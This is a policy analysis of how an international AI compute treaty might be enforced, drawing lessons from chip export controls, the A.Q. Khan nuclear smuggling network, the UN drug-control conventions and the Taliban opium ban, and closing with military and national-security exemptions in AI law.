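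Chinese officials would also have information that outsiders have to piece together. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and other data to find that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. A government could find many more in its own procurement records. The smuggling estimates therefore probably overstate how many chips would escape a treaty that both countries sincerely enforced. They better indicate what would happen if one party cheated or an important chip-importing country stayed out of the treaty.

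Enforcement at home would be harder in a different way, because export officials can concentrate on shipments that cross a border, while most of the chips a treaty agency would look for never have to leave the country. Under the November rule, when an American company receives advanced chips at its data centre in Malaysia, the exporter must report the product, quantity and destination to BIS the following month, but no equivalent duty covers the same company's chips in Virginia.

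Congress could extend these reports to domestic sales fairly easily, since the manufacturers already have the records. Finding chips that customers have resold would take more work. But a national agency would have a great advantage over BIS, because it could get a warrant from its own courts instead of asking a foreign government to let it in. Commerce took at least five months after opening the Megaspeed inquiry to visit the company.

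## The A.Q. Khan network and weak national laws

The nuclear trade is a closer test of how treaty parties police their own companies than American chip controls, which are one country's rules and which China never agreed to. From the 1980s until 2003 a private network sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist whose laboratory enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. Pakistan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but most of Khan's suppliers worked in countries that had.

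Under Article III of the NPT, those countries had promised not to supply enrichment equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors could monitor the nuclear material. This promise bound an engineer in Switzerland or a factory in Malaysia only as far as national law required. The network operated in more than 30 countries, according to the IAEA. Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that it had about 50 key members.

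### How the network divided the work

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the atoms that can fuel a bomb from slightly heavier ones that can't. One machine achieves very little, so a weapons programme needs thousands. Khan learned the technology in the early 1970s at a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a European enrichment company. His colleague Frits Veerman warned that Khan was spying, but nobody listened and Veerman lost his job. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and built up a group of foreign suppliers for the country, some of whom later helped him sell the technology to others.

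The most detailed official account of the Libyan deal is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). It relies heavily on statements by Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan after winning contracts to sell air conditioners to his laboratory. The roles described below come mainly from that account and from court cases.

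| Country | Role |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's laboratory supplied centrifuges; Tahir said that flights from Pakistan also took centrifuges and uranium gas to Libya |
| Dubai (UAE) | Tahir's companies placed orders, received parts and shipped them on |
| Malaysia | A factory called SCOPE machined aluminium centrifuge parts |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco supplied valves, machine tools and technical advice |
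| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, helped to design the pipework for Libya's plant |
| Netherlands | Khan acquired his knowledge there; Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days, supplied parts to Pakistan |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges had the pipework built |
| Turkey | Two engineers allegedly supplied castings and electrical equipment |

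Officials in any one of these countries could see only a small part of the scheme, and much of it looked like ordinary engineering.

### Gaps in the law

Tahir said Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir moved them through Dubai onto an Iranian company's ship, and an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Until 2007, the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had no export-control law that adequately covered such goods in transit.

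Malaysia's laws had a similar gap for brokers, the people who arrange sales between other parties. Malaysia never charged Tahir with a crime, but detained him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed imprisonment without trial. A minister told parliament that the network could have put Malaysia in breach of the NPT and exposed it to economic sanctions, according to Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*. In 2010, Malaysia passed a law covering brokering and transit.

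Parts on no control list caused a different problem. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the police described the metal as uncontrolled. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear agencies could not confirm from photographs that the finished parts belonged to a centrifuge.

In 1998 a German court convicted Ernst Piffl, who had supplied Khan's laboratory with unfinished metal tubes. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, his defence called them plain pipes, which were not on the nuclear control list. Despite the conviction, the argument shows how an exporter can exploit a list by stopping one step short of the finished product. Many countries now have a "catch-all" clause, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if they may be destined for a weapons programme.

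SCOPE's order also shows how weak the checks on end users were. Tahir had told the company the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and SCOPE said its customer in Dubai never disclosed their final use, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Urs Tinner, a consultant Tahir had placed in the factory, took back the drawings each time workers finished a component. He also deleted the computer copies, and he reportedly took a hard disk and his personnel file when he left in October 2003. Staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

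The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing about centrifuges. That may be true, but the prime minister's son had a stake in the parent company, so an independent investigation would have been more convincing.

Governments also kept intelligence from prosecutors. In the Lerch case, Germany made 15 requests for legal help abroad, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia responded properly, according to the U.S. Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008). A prosecutor told the consulate that they had settled because of the poor response. The United States and Britain were among the countries that answered partly or not at all. Yet South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007) thanked both countries for evidence or other help against Wisser, so they could cooperate when they chose to.

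### The interception of the BBC China

SCOPE sent its parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by then and followed a shipment to Dubai, where they watched its transfer to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. President Bush gave this account in a 2004 speech, quoted on the website of the Malaysian politician Lim Kit Siang. The ship's manifest listed the cargo as "used machine parts".

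German officials contacted the shipping company, and an American warship escorted the *BBC China* to port after it passed through the Suez Canal, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Officials searched the ship at Taranto in Italy on 4 October 2003 and removed five containers. The Malaysian police list of the contents totals about 25,400 aluminium parts, including 2,208 centrifuge casings. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme.

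Ordinary export controls contributed almost nothing to this success. Customs officers in Malaysia and Dubai had let the parts through, and the seizure depended on spies and a cooperative shipowner. Tahir claimed that a Turkish consignment on the same ship still reached Libya, and that he sent more electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later.

The CIA and MI6 first met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch about the case on 10 November, 37 days after the search. Malaysia, which was responsible for policing SCOPE, therefore seems to have learned about the factory's real work from foreign governments, after the last shipment had left.

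### What happened to the people involved

Butler, Salama and Spector (2006) found that most of Khan's accomplices were still free two years after President Bush said that the United States had broken the network. Later prosecutions produced some long sentences but little time in prison. The table draws on the official accounts above, Dawn's *Malaysia frees Sri Lankan in nuclear parts case*, Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*, Expatica (2008), and *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman* (2009) by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade.

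| Person | Charge | Outcome | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | None | Pardon in 2004 after a confession | Several years of house arrest |
| Tahir | None | Detention without trial; release in June 2008 | Four years |
| Urs Tinner | Breaking Swiss law on war materiel | 50 months | 50 months, before trial |
| Marco Tinner | The same | 41 months | 41 months, before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | The same | Two years, suspended | Five months, before trial |
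| Lerch | Breaking German export-control law | Five and a half years; payment of €3.5 million | 22 months, before trial |
| Slebos | Illegal exports to Pakistan | 18 months, six of them suspended; €135,000 in fines | 12 months due after the 2009 appeal |
| Wisser | Seven counts, including illegal manufacture, export and forgery | 18 years, suspended; confiscation of €2.8 million and 6 million rand | Three years' correctional supervision |
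| Geiges | Five counts under non-proliferation and nuclear law | 13 years, suspended; he was gravely ill | No prison term |

Accounts of the sentences differ in some details. Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner's as 2.4 years, probably a mistake for 3.4, since Swissinfo and DW both report 41 months. An American cable published by Scoop includes Wisser's three years of supervision, in effect house arrest, in his 18-year sentence.

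Switzerland nearly lost the Tinner case. The family had begun working for the CIA by June 2003, when they signed a $1 million contract with one of its front companies. After Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation in 2004, senior American officials pressed Switzerland to treat the family leniently. The Swiss government then secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

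Prosecutors saved the case because copies of the missing files had survived in other archives and Swiss officials had already shared evidence with foreign governments and the IAEA. The court criticised the penalties in the plea bargain as far too light, but it accepted the deal in September 2012, partly because a full trial might have collapsed without the missing files.

The financial penalties were also weak by the standards of the deterrence model. The judges presented evidence that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir, but the agreed fines were fairly small. Lerch had to pay roughly what he had earned, which removed his gain but added no further financial penalty.

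### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which let it bind all member states without waiting for them to ratify a treaty. Pakistan was on the Council at the time and voted in favour.

The resolution forbids states to support private actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such activity, including helping or paying for it. States must also secure sensitive materials, police their borders against trafficking and brokering, and control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export. They must also establish controls on end users and penalties for violations.

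These duties address most of the gaps in the Khan case, but the resolution does not oblige intelligence agencies to give prosecutors what they know. It also defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority. Khan later claimed that Pakistan's government had been fully aware of his activities, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. If a government had authorised such sales, the ban on private trafficking would not clearly apply to the seller, though the government would still have a duty to control exports.

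A Council committee tracks progress. For each country, its experts fill in a matrix, a table that records whether a law and penalties exist for each duty. They rely largely on governments' own reports. The resolution contains no sanctions for states that fail to comply, so the Council would have to agree on a separate response.

The United Nations reported that 156 of its 193 members had named an official contact for the resolution by November 2025. That is a very modest test of compliance. In March 2026, the committee had only six of its nine experts (Security Council Report, 2026). It had only recently published its first voluntary guide to national export controls, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The next full review is due in 2027, and the committee's chair has called full implementation "a long-term task".

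### An independent ranking

*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) checked the official matrices against national laws and other public evidence. It found that only 76 of 200 countries and territories had export laws covering both nuclear goods and civilian goods with nuclear uses. It also scored each country on 104 indicators, and the average was 579 out of a possible 1,300 points. Six of the countries in the Khan case scored as follows.

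| Country | Overall rank | Legislation (out of 200) | Enforcement (out of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11 | 198 | 332 |
| Netherlands | 13 | 199 | 331 |
| Switzerland | 29 | 191 | 288 |
| South Africa | 41 | 189 | 282 |
| Turkey | 60 | 188 | 188 |
| Pakistan | 98 | 196 | 126 |

Pakistan scores higher than Switzerland on legislation but less than half as high on enforcement. A treaty body that counted only statutes would see almost no difference among the six. The UAE and Malaysia now rank 36th and 40th, which suggests a country can repair weak laws within two decades if it has enough money and reason to do so.

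China scores 197 for legislation and 58 for enforcement. The low enforcement score may reflect a choice about which trade to stop rather than a lack of capacity to police exporters. The index also relies on public information and some expert judgement, and good enforcement is harder to observe from outside than a published law. That makes the index more useful for finding gaps than for predicting whether a country would enforce an AI treaty.

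### Whether better laws would have stopped Khan

Weak law seems to partly explain where the network operated. According to the Malaysian police, Tahir planned in 2001 to make centrifuge parts in Turkey but went to SCOPE in Malaysia instead. In 2000, Turkey had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls. The police do not give Tahir's reason, so the timing may be a coincidence, but Malaysia was a convenient place to make parts without attracting attention.

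The explanation is weaker for Europe and South Africa, where courts convicted people under laws already in force when they broke them. The Dutch case offers evidence of both weak law and a lack of political will. Slebos admitted that he had supplied Khan's project since 1977, and a court sentenced him to a year in prison in 1985. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that an appeal court reduced this to a suspended sentence and a fine because prosecutors had not proved that he intended the goods for nuclear use. A better-written offence might have stopped him then. But the same group argues that Dutch agencies had known about his dealings since the late 1970s and that politicians lacked the will to act.

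Foreign policy also protected Khan himself. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in 1975 because it wanted to watch him. Pakistan later pardoned him and refused to let foreign investigators question him. Albright and Rietz think he made the deals with Libya and Iran without his government's authority, and they largely doubt his claim that he was following orders. Even if they are right, Pakistan failed to control the head of its secret laboratory. An export law would have done little to stop him unless someone had the power to inspect that laboratory.

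The intelligence agencies had a defensible reason to wait, because arresting one supplier early might have warned the others. Albright and Rietz consider recruiting the Tinners far more successful than the later attempts to protect them from prosecution. But Iran received centrifuges while the network remained in business. State protection and intelligence priorities probably did more than weak law to keep the network alive for so long. Better laws in Dubai and Malaysia would still have made its work harder and given prosecutors there a basis for charges.

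### Chips, model weights and expertise

The methods Khan's network used to move goods would also work for AI chips, and chip-smuggling cases already involve intermediaries, false end users and shipments through third countries. An AI treaty should therefore require laws on brokering and transit even in countries that make no chips and train no large models. Chips are easier to identify than centrifuge parts, because an inspector can recognise an H100 but may not be able to tell whether a part is meant for a centrifuge or an oil pump.

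On the other hand, Libya needed many parts from specialists in several countries, which gave investigators many chances to find an informant. A group that wants to train a forbidden model can buy complete servers from one dealer, so it would probably need far fewer accomplices.

Model weights would be much harder to intercept, since there is no ship to stop. The Swiss government controlled the investigation and ordered the destruction of the Tinner files, yet it could not eliminate every copy. A company that sold or leaked a model would find it even harder to get it back. Authorities could protect the weights before a theft or try to stop people from running them afterwards, but a law based on border checks would do neither.

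The network spread expertise through people as well as drawings. Khan brought his knowledge from the Netherlands, Urs Tinner advised the factory in Malaysia, and Tahir said that Libyan technicians took courses in Spain on how to use a lathe. Licences for technical assistance could cover similar advice and training in AI, but they would not stop an expert from changing jobs and using what he already knew.

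Intelligence agencies would also have less time to monitor a violation before intervening. About ten months passed between SCOPE's first shipment and the search at Taranto, and Libya still had no working enrichment plant by then. In ten months, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 25 training runs at MIRI's proposed compute ceiling.

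## Drug-control treaties and the prohibition of valuable goods

The drug trade has hundreds of millions of customers, whereas the Khan network had about 50 key members. Governments have tried to control the drug trade by treaty since before the First World War. Three UN conventions now preserve a lawful trade in medicines and require governments to suppress the rest, much as an AI treaty would permit some chips and training runs and forbid others.

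### How the conventions work

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers 136 drugs, including opium, coca, cannabis and many synthetic painkillers (International Narcotics Control Board [INCB], *Narcotic Drugs 2024*). The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 added sedatives, stimulants and hallucinogens. A third convention, of 1988, deals with trafficking and added rules on money laundering and on precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs (INCB 2026). The INCB, a body of 13 experts, monitors all three treaties.

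The first two conventions oblige governments to license the manufacture and trade of controlled drugs. The 1988 Convention imposes the widest duties to punish. Its parties must make it a crime to produce, sell or traffic in controlled drugs and, subject to their constitutions, to possess them for personal use.

Suppose a country's hospitals need morphine. The government sends the Board an estimate of next year's requirements, and once the Board confirms it, the estimate helps set a ceiling on what the country may make and import. A company that wants to import morphine applies to its own government for an authorisation. The exporting country's officials check that the authorisation is genuine and that the shipment fits within the importing country's estimate before they let it leave. Both governments later report the trade to the Board, which looks for mismatches.

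INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025) sets out the annual limit for each drug:

manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other products + exports + planned additions to stock + special purposes

A country that uses 60 kg of morphine, turns 20 kg into other medicines, exports 10 kg and adds 10 kg to its stock may therefore make or import no more than 100 kg in total that year. Governments cannot escape the limit by failing to file estimates. The Board set estimates for 33 countries in 2024, and the system also covers states that have not joined the treaties, according to UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026).

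Many precursors have too many industrial uses to ration in this way. Instead, an importing government can demand advance notice of every shipment, and 121 governments had done so by late 2024. In March 2025 officials used the Board's online notification system to stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only the previous December. That was much faster than the national updates to the chemical weapons list, which were still incomplete after five years. However, one interception does not show that every country had changed its law.

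The Board has little power over a government that refuses to cooperate. It can ask for an explanation, bring the matter to other UN bodies and, as a last resort, recommend that parties stop trading drugs with the country. It has been asking to visit the Philippines since 2017. In 2024 the UN's shortage of money halted all of the Board's country visits.

### Lawful supply and the American opioid crisis

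The Board calls diversion of lawfully made narcotic drugs "very low" and says that diversion of psychotropic substances has virtually stopped. Its best evidence that trade controls work is the decline in diversion after they were extended to more drugs. The 1971 Convention did not require import and export authorisations for two of its four lists of substances, and traffickers widely diverted drugs on those lists in the 1970s and 1980s. The UN then asked governments to require authorisations for these drugs too, and all the major trading countries now do. The Board has identified only one diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years. However, illegal laboratories also became better at making their own drugs over this period, which gave traffickers less reason to divert medicines, so the authorisations may not explain the whole decline.

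The Board also depends on reports that many governments fail to send. At a UN meeting in March 2026 the American delegate complained that fewer than half of states had filed their estimates on time and a quarter had filed none, according to notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). Another 27 had sent no information on precursors for more than ten years. When the Board queried 745 mismatches in the 2022 trade in psychotropic substances, only 65 of the 114 governments replied. In most of the replies it received about narcotic drugs, governments blamed clerical errors.

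These figures mainly concern trade between countries. In the United States, licensed drugs did great harm after passing every check in the treaties. Purdue Pharma and other companies promoted opioid painkillers, doctors overprescribed them, and licensed distributors kept filling orders that should have alarmed them. Distributors sent about 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted nearly 280,000 overdose deaths involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2021.

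The American government had approved the production. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets a yearly national quota for each such drug, and the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had raised the oxycodone quota by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013. World manufacture of oxycodone peaked at 138.1 tonnes in 2013 and had halved by 2022. The Board thinks stricter national controls may have caused the fall.

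The treaty limits are based on each government's own estimate of medical need, so they did not prevent this. As American doctors prescribed more, the amount allowed under the treaty rose. An AI treaty that let governments declare how many chips they needed would have the same weakness, especially if officials based their estimates on industry figures.

### Illicit production

Licensed manufacturers around the world made 50.7 kg of cocaine in 2023. Illegal producers made an estimated 3,708 tonnes, about 73,000 times as much, according to ReliefWeb. Zohar reports that illegal production was about 4,100 tonnes in 2024, with purity rising and prices falling in many markets.

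The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates how much pure cocaine the coca crop could yield. This estimated output rose more than fourfold between 2014 and 2024. Seizures broadly kept pace, reaching 2,275 tonnes in 2023 and a new record in 2024. UNODC reports a correlation of 0.95 between output and seizures since 2005, which suggests that seizures have risen mainly because production has.

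The weight of cocaine police seized in 2023 was equal to 61% of output, but the share they intercepted was lower because the output figure is for pure cocaine and much of what police seize has been diluted. UNODC thinks the amount left for consumers after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) estimates that courts convicted about 2.2 million people of drug offences in 2024. With 331 million users, that is one conviction for every 150 users. *Four takeaways from this year's World Drug Report* (2026), published by Transform Drug Policy Foundation, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, calls the system a "staggering generational failure". The trend in cocaine supports a harsh judgment, but it does not show how much people would consume if companies could advertise cocaine and sell it in shops.

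### Risks and prices

The economics of the trade help explain why large seizures achieve so little. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that enforcement works mainly by making drugs more expensive. Dealers charge more to make up for the risk of prison, lost goods and violence from other criminals, and customers then buy somewhat less.

How much enforcement raises the price of a drug depends on where in the supply chain the police act. In an illustrative example, cocaine costs $2,000 a kilo in Colombia and $100,000 a kilo on the street in an American city. If customs officers seize 20% of shipments, a smuggler has to send 125 kg to deliver 100 kg. The lost 25 kg cost $50,000 to replace, or $500 for each kilo delivered. Doubling the seizure rate to 40% raises this to about $1,330. The extra $830 adds less than 1% to the street price.

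Suppose also that a street dealer sells one kilo a year, has a 10% chance of a two-year prison sentence and would want $50,000 for each year in prison. The dealer needs 0.10 × 2 × $50,000, or $10,000 a kilo, to compensate for the risk. If the police double the chance of prison, the price rises by another $10,000, or 10%. If customers then buy 5% less, the number of dealers in prison still roughly doubles.

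American experience suggests that the gains from extra enforcement are small. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt reported in *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* (2004) that the number of drug prisoners grew fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. They estimated that harsher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5% to 15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been, though its price was falling steeply. Harold Pollack and Reuter concluded in *Does Tougher Enforcement Make Drugs More Expensive?* (2014) that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further.

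### The Taliban's opium ban

A determined government can cut production quickly if it controls the land. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 and banned opium poppy in April 2022. They mostly let farmers harvest the crop already in the ground, so the effect first appeared in 2023. The figures below come from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), its earlier surveys, KabulNow (2026) and Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025).

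| Year | Land under opium poppy (hectares) | Opium produced (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | About 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |

Drought contributed to the fall in 2025 but cannot explain a drop of about 95% that has lasted for three harvests. Afghanistan had joined the 1961 and 1988 conventions decades earlier, and the United States spent roughly $9 billion fighting drugs there between 2002 and 2021 without preventing large opium harvests. The Taliban reduced the harvests without international recognition as a government. Political will and physical control of the countryside evidently mattered more than the treaty commitment.

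Farmers bore much of the cost. Euronews reported that 85% of families in the northern provinces could not replace their income from poppy. More than 40% of available farmland lay fallow, partly because farmers had no profitable alternative, according to the BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025).

The survey praises the ban's "scale and durability", but farmers still have a strong incentive to plant poppies. Dry opium sold for $570 a kilo in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN survey finds Afghanistan’s opium farming falls 20% in 2025* (2025), compared with about $100 before the ban. An earlier Taliban ban cut the poppy area from about 82,000 hectares in 2000 to 8,000 in 2001, but farmers planted about 74,000 the next year, after the Taliban lost power. The present ban has lasted longer, but the government has not changed since it began.

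The effect on consumers has been small so far. UNODC's *List of findings* puts the share of people using opiates at 0.61% in 2020 and 0.57% in 2024. One reason is that traders held large stocks, which UNODC thought could last until the end of 2026. A treaty that stopped the production of AI chips would face a worse version of this problem, because the millions of existing chips, unlike opium, are not used up when people use them and can run for years.

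### Displacement and substitution

Some production has moved to other countries, but most of the Afghan loss has not been replaced. *Myanmar* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the country's poppy area reached 53,100 hectares in 2025, its highest in ten years. The increase began in 2020, before the Afghan ban, and conflict and economic collapse contributed much to it. *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC* (Drink and Drugs News) reports that Myanmar's output more than doubled to over 1,000 tonnes, compared with the 5,900 tonnes lost in Afghanistan. World opium production in 2025 was still more than 70% below its 2022 level.

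Smuggling routes may be easier to move than farms. UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) describes traffickers switching from the big North Sea ports to smaller ones in southern Europe.

Synthetic substitutes could do more lasting harm to the opium ban's results. Laboratories can make fentanyl and nitazenes, another family of very strong synthetic opioids, without poppies, and UNODC warns that the market's shift towards them may be permanent. Governments have also identified nearly 1,500 new psychoactive substances since 2005, many of them designed to fall outside existing bans, and 118 appeared for the first time in 2024.

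Some governments have responded by banning whole groups of substances instead of naming each one. Britain controls nitazenes as a group, and Singapore told the March 2026 meeting that its law is now based on a substance's capacity to affect the mind, not its chemical structure. Researchers could evade an AI treaty that listed forbidden training methods in the same way, by altering a method until it no longer matched the list. A rule based on what a method achieves would be harder to evade, but officials would have to test the method to know whether the rule applied.

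The European Union told the same meeting that after a coordinated move against precursors for amphetamine-type drugs, criminals took two years to find alternatives. That delay was a modest gain for drug control, but a similar one could be valuable to an AI treaty meant to buy time for safety research.

### Cannabis and open departure from the treaties

In 2013 Uruguay became the first country to legalise cannabis for non-medical use, although the 1961 Convention limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes. Canada followed in 2018, when Parliament passed a bill that the Board had warned in 2017 would be incompatible with the treaty. Leafly, a cannabis trade site, quoted the warning.

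Neither Uruguay nor Canada suffered any serious penalty under the treaties. The Board visited Uruguay in 2023, told it again that its law was inconsistent with the conventions, and continued the dialogue. In a single report, the Board both finds Canada in breach and thanks it for taking part in the Board's programmes. The Board's one real sanction, a recommendation to stop trading drugs with a country, would suit these cases poorly because it could deprive hospital patients of medicines. IDPC and GDPO (2023), two drug-policy research groups, quote international lawyers who regard treaty breaches as normal and ask whether the law has means to respond, though for cannabis it has very few that governments would be willing to use.

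In 2015 cannabis was legal in Uruguay and five American states, according to Transform Drug Policy Foundation. By December 2025 the list included Canada, Uruguay and 28 American jurisdictions, according to UNODC's *Cannabis legalization and regulations*. Germany and Luxembourg have allowed people to grow their own cannabis. Russia told the March 2026 meeting that a growing number of countries were "openly violating" the conventions. The UN drugs commission had always adopted its resolutions by consensus until 2024, when it first voted on them, and in 2025 members asked for a vote on every draft.

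The American case differs slightly because cannabis remains illegal under federal law, which the Board considers consistent with the treaties. But the federal government cannot order state police to enforce that law and has mostly chosen not to prosecute businesses that follow state rules. A federal ban on training runs would face the same problem mainly with small clusters, where the government would need local police.

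The rest of the system has survived. Canada still takes part in the controls on medicines and precursors, and other countries lost little when Canadians began buying cannabis legally. If the United States openly trained models above an agreed ceiling, China would fear falling behind and have a strong reason to do the same. An open breach by a major party would therefore do more damage to an AI treaty than legal cannabis has done to the drug conventions.

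### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI chips are easier to control than drugs in most respects. Trained models and research methods are harder.

| Property | Illegal drugs | AI chips | Models and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | Small, and tiny for fentanyl | Heavy servers that need power and cooling | Files and ideas |
| Producers | Many farmers and hidden laboratories | A few companies | A few leading developers, thousands of capable researchers |
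| Visibility | Poppy fields visible for months; laboratories easy to hide | Large sites visible; small clusters easy to hide | Almost none |
| Buyers | 331 million users | Companies, universities and governments | Potentially anyone with suitable hardware |
| Copying | Each dose has to be made | Each chip has to be made | Almost free |
| Tolerance for leakage | High | Depends on the size of the smallest dangerous cluster | Possibly none for the most dangerous models |

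According to the Board, the three tonnes of fentanyl precursor that officials stopped in 2025 could have made up to 1.6 billion fatal doses. By comparison, 1,000 H100s fill 125 servers that weigh about 16 tonnes and need a megawatt of electricity. The drug conventions' system of paired import and export authorisations is also attractive for chips because few companies manufacture them. Under such a system, Malaysia would have declared how many advanced chips it needed, and exporters could not lawfully have shipped more. The authorisations would not stop a dishonest buyer from reselling the chips inside the country, so governments would still need a register.

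The risks-and-prices model applies less well to AI because the buyers are different. Raising the price of a drug reduces consumption somewhat because millions of people each buy a little less, whereas a developer needs only one successful training run. A black market that charged ten times the earlier estimate of $840,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP would deter a student but not a large company or a government. But a company that wanted to sell a forbidden model to the public would have to advertise it, which would make the company much easier to catch than a street dealer.

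A gang that loses a tonne of cocaine has to make or buy more, even if replacing it is cheap, whereas the owner of a seized AI model may have another copy.

Drug control can also fail often and still do some good, because each kilo that police intercept is one that nobody consumes. Partial enforcement does much less good when the ban covers a system that could cause a catastrophe. If a government had a 95% chance of stopping each secret attempt, and developers made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To bring this below 5%, the government would need a more than 99.7% chance of stopping each attempt, which is far higher than any drug agency's interception rate.

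A treaty can make enforcement easier by setting its limit well below the level its drafters fear. Models above MIRI's ceiling are already in public use, so one illegal run just above it would probably not be disastrous. Such a treaty could tolerate some violations at first, as drug control does. But the safety margin would shrink as training methods improved, and it would not protect against a single run far above the ceiling.

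## Government and military programmes exempt from the rules

An agency that polices AI companies can usually do little about the state's own armed forces and intelligence services. The law that creates the agency often exempts defence work, and inspectors may lack the security clearance to enter the buildings where that work is done. The agency's head tends to answer to the same president or prime minister who would have ordered any secret project.

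The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission polices commercial power plants but generally has no authority over the navy's reactors or the Energy Department's weapons plants. The State Department is the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it must coordinate with a group that includes the secretaries of defence and energy, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998). This gives a role in enforcement to departments that know their own sites best but also have the most to hide from inspectors.

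Outside agencies sometimes manage to police military programmes. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs. Rockwell, the company that ran it, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge the Energy Department, which owned the plant. An AI statute could likewise keep contractors liable for forbidden training runs even if no court would punish the ministry that paid for the work.

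### What four clauses take away

An exemption can release a government from the rule itself, from inspection, or only from having to reveal certain details. A government exempt only from inspection or disclosure is still bound by the rule, so it violates the treaty if it secretly breaks that rule.

| Clause | Duty to obey the rule | Inspection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Removed | Removed | Removed |
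| Council of Europe AI Convention, Article 3(2) | Optional, though other international law still applies | The treaty has no inspectors | Optional |
| US chemical weapons Act of 1998, section 307 | Remains | The president may refuse it | Remains |
| US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, Article 1(b) | Not affected | Removed | Removed |

The EU clause goes furthest, excluding AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", so it exempts private contractors as well as armies. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept this wording, which appears in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*. The clause mentions only AI systems, while the Act's exclusions for research also mention AI models. The Commission could therefore argue that a general-purpose model remains subject to the Act even when a defence ministry buys it. It probably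 would not pursue this argument, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state.

Courts may narrow the AI Act's national-security exemption. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exemption conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that member states are exempt from EU law on national-security grounds only when they act without involving private companies. She also notes that a system used for both national security and ordinary policing must still comply with the Act.

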